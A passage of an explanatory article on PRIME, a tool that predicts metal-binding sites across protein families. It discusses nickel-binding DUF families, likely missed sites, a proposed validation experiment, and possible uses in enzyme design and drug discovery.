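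Another family, DUF6702, binds nickel far more tightly. Half of the protein is bound to nickel at a concentration of 5.6 picomoles per litre, compared with 18 nanomoles per litre for DUF4198. Franco Cairo and colleagues couldn't crystallize it with a metal, and AlphaFold 3 doesn't support nickel, so they modelled it with copper and cobalt and checked the copper model against magnetic measurements. They found no significant enzyme activity and suggest that the protein captures or transports metals, but they haven't confirmed this.

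These results make PRIME's central claim more believable, since they show that Pfam contains previously unidentified metal-binding families. They also suggest that PRIME might miss some sites. The nickel site in DUF4198 forms only after the cell removes the signal sequence, but models in the AlphaFold database generally include that sequence. In those models, the histidine is in the middle of a chain, with its backbone nitrogen already bonded to the residue before it. The real number of unrecorded families could therefore be higher than PRIME's screen suggests, even if many of the 79 it identified are wrong.

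A small experiment could settle much of the uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory picked 20 of the 79 families at random, purified one protein from each and found the predicted metal in 15. The true success rate would probably lie between about 51% and 91%, which would rule out the most pessimistic estimate above. Replacing the predicted binding residues in those 15 proteins would show whether the metal binds where PRIME predicted. Testing some families that PRIME rejected would show how many metal-binding families it misses.

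### Finding targets and designing proteins

PRIME can help biologists decide what to test without being very accurate. If only 24 of the 79 families actually bound metal, a laboratory that tested ten would expect to find about three new metal-binding families. That would be a good result for most searches of uncharacterized proteins. Developing the new enzymes and drugs that Hokkaido University hopes for would require much more than a correct list of binding sites.

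In enzyme design, researchers add a metal to a protein so that it can carry out a new reaction. *Geometric deep learning-enabled metal-binding site identification and grafting* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MeSiteIG, a program that does part of this task. It searches a protein's pockets and surface for three residues whose backbone atoms are arranged like those of a known metal site. It then replaces their side chains with ones that bind the metal, without changing the backbone. Yu and colleagues used it to computationally add metal sites to antibodies and to the pockets of proteins that are not metalloenzymes.

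PRIME does the reverse and finds metal sites in a finished protein, so a designer could use it to check such proposals. But a newly designed site has no evolutionary history, so PRIME-seq might give its residues low scores, and PRIME would then reject a design that might work. To work as an enzyme, the protein must not only bind the metal but also hold the starting material in the right position beside it and release the product afterwards.

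Targeting metal-binding sites is a sound approach to drug discovery. Captopril, a common blood-pressure drug, works by attaching to the zinc in an enzyme. *From Microbes to Medicine*, a review of possible antibacterial drugs, suggests that disrupting how bacteria handle metals could help against strains that resist existing treatments. One possible target is ZinT, an *E. coli* protein that helps the bacterium resist toxic metals such as cadmium. Researchers have identified ZinT's metal-binding motifs from its structure, and these could guide the design of drugs that block it.

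PRIME could suggest more proteins of this kind. Drug developers would still have to find out whether the bacterium needs the protein to survive or cause disease, and whether human proteins have a similar site that the drug would also affect. Hokkaido University also mentions zinc deficiency and anaemia in its English release, but these come from a shortage of metal in the body. Knowing where the metal binds may help explain their effects, but developing a treatment would take much more work.

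Some medicines contain a metal, particularly cancer drugs, and developers want to know where in a protein they attach. Levy and Rothlisberger, who tried Metal3D on this problem, describe their work as a first step toward an approach in which fast programs pick out likely places and slower, more accurate calculations then examine each one. PRIME could do the fast search, but these drugs would pose a new difficulty because their metal usually arrives with other atoms already attached, which take up space and leave fewer positions for the protein's donor atoms. PRIME learned from the metal sites in deposited structures, and Hokkaido University reports no test on metal-based drugs. Xu and Onoda plan to add rarer metals, which might include some of those in medicines, but these also have the fewest structures to learn from.
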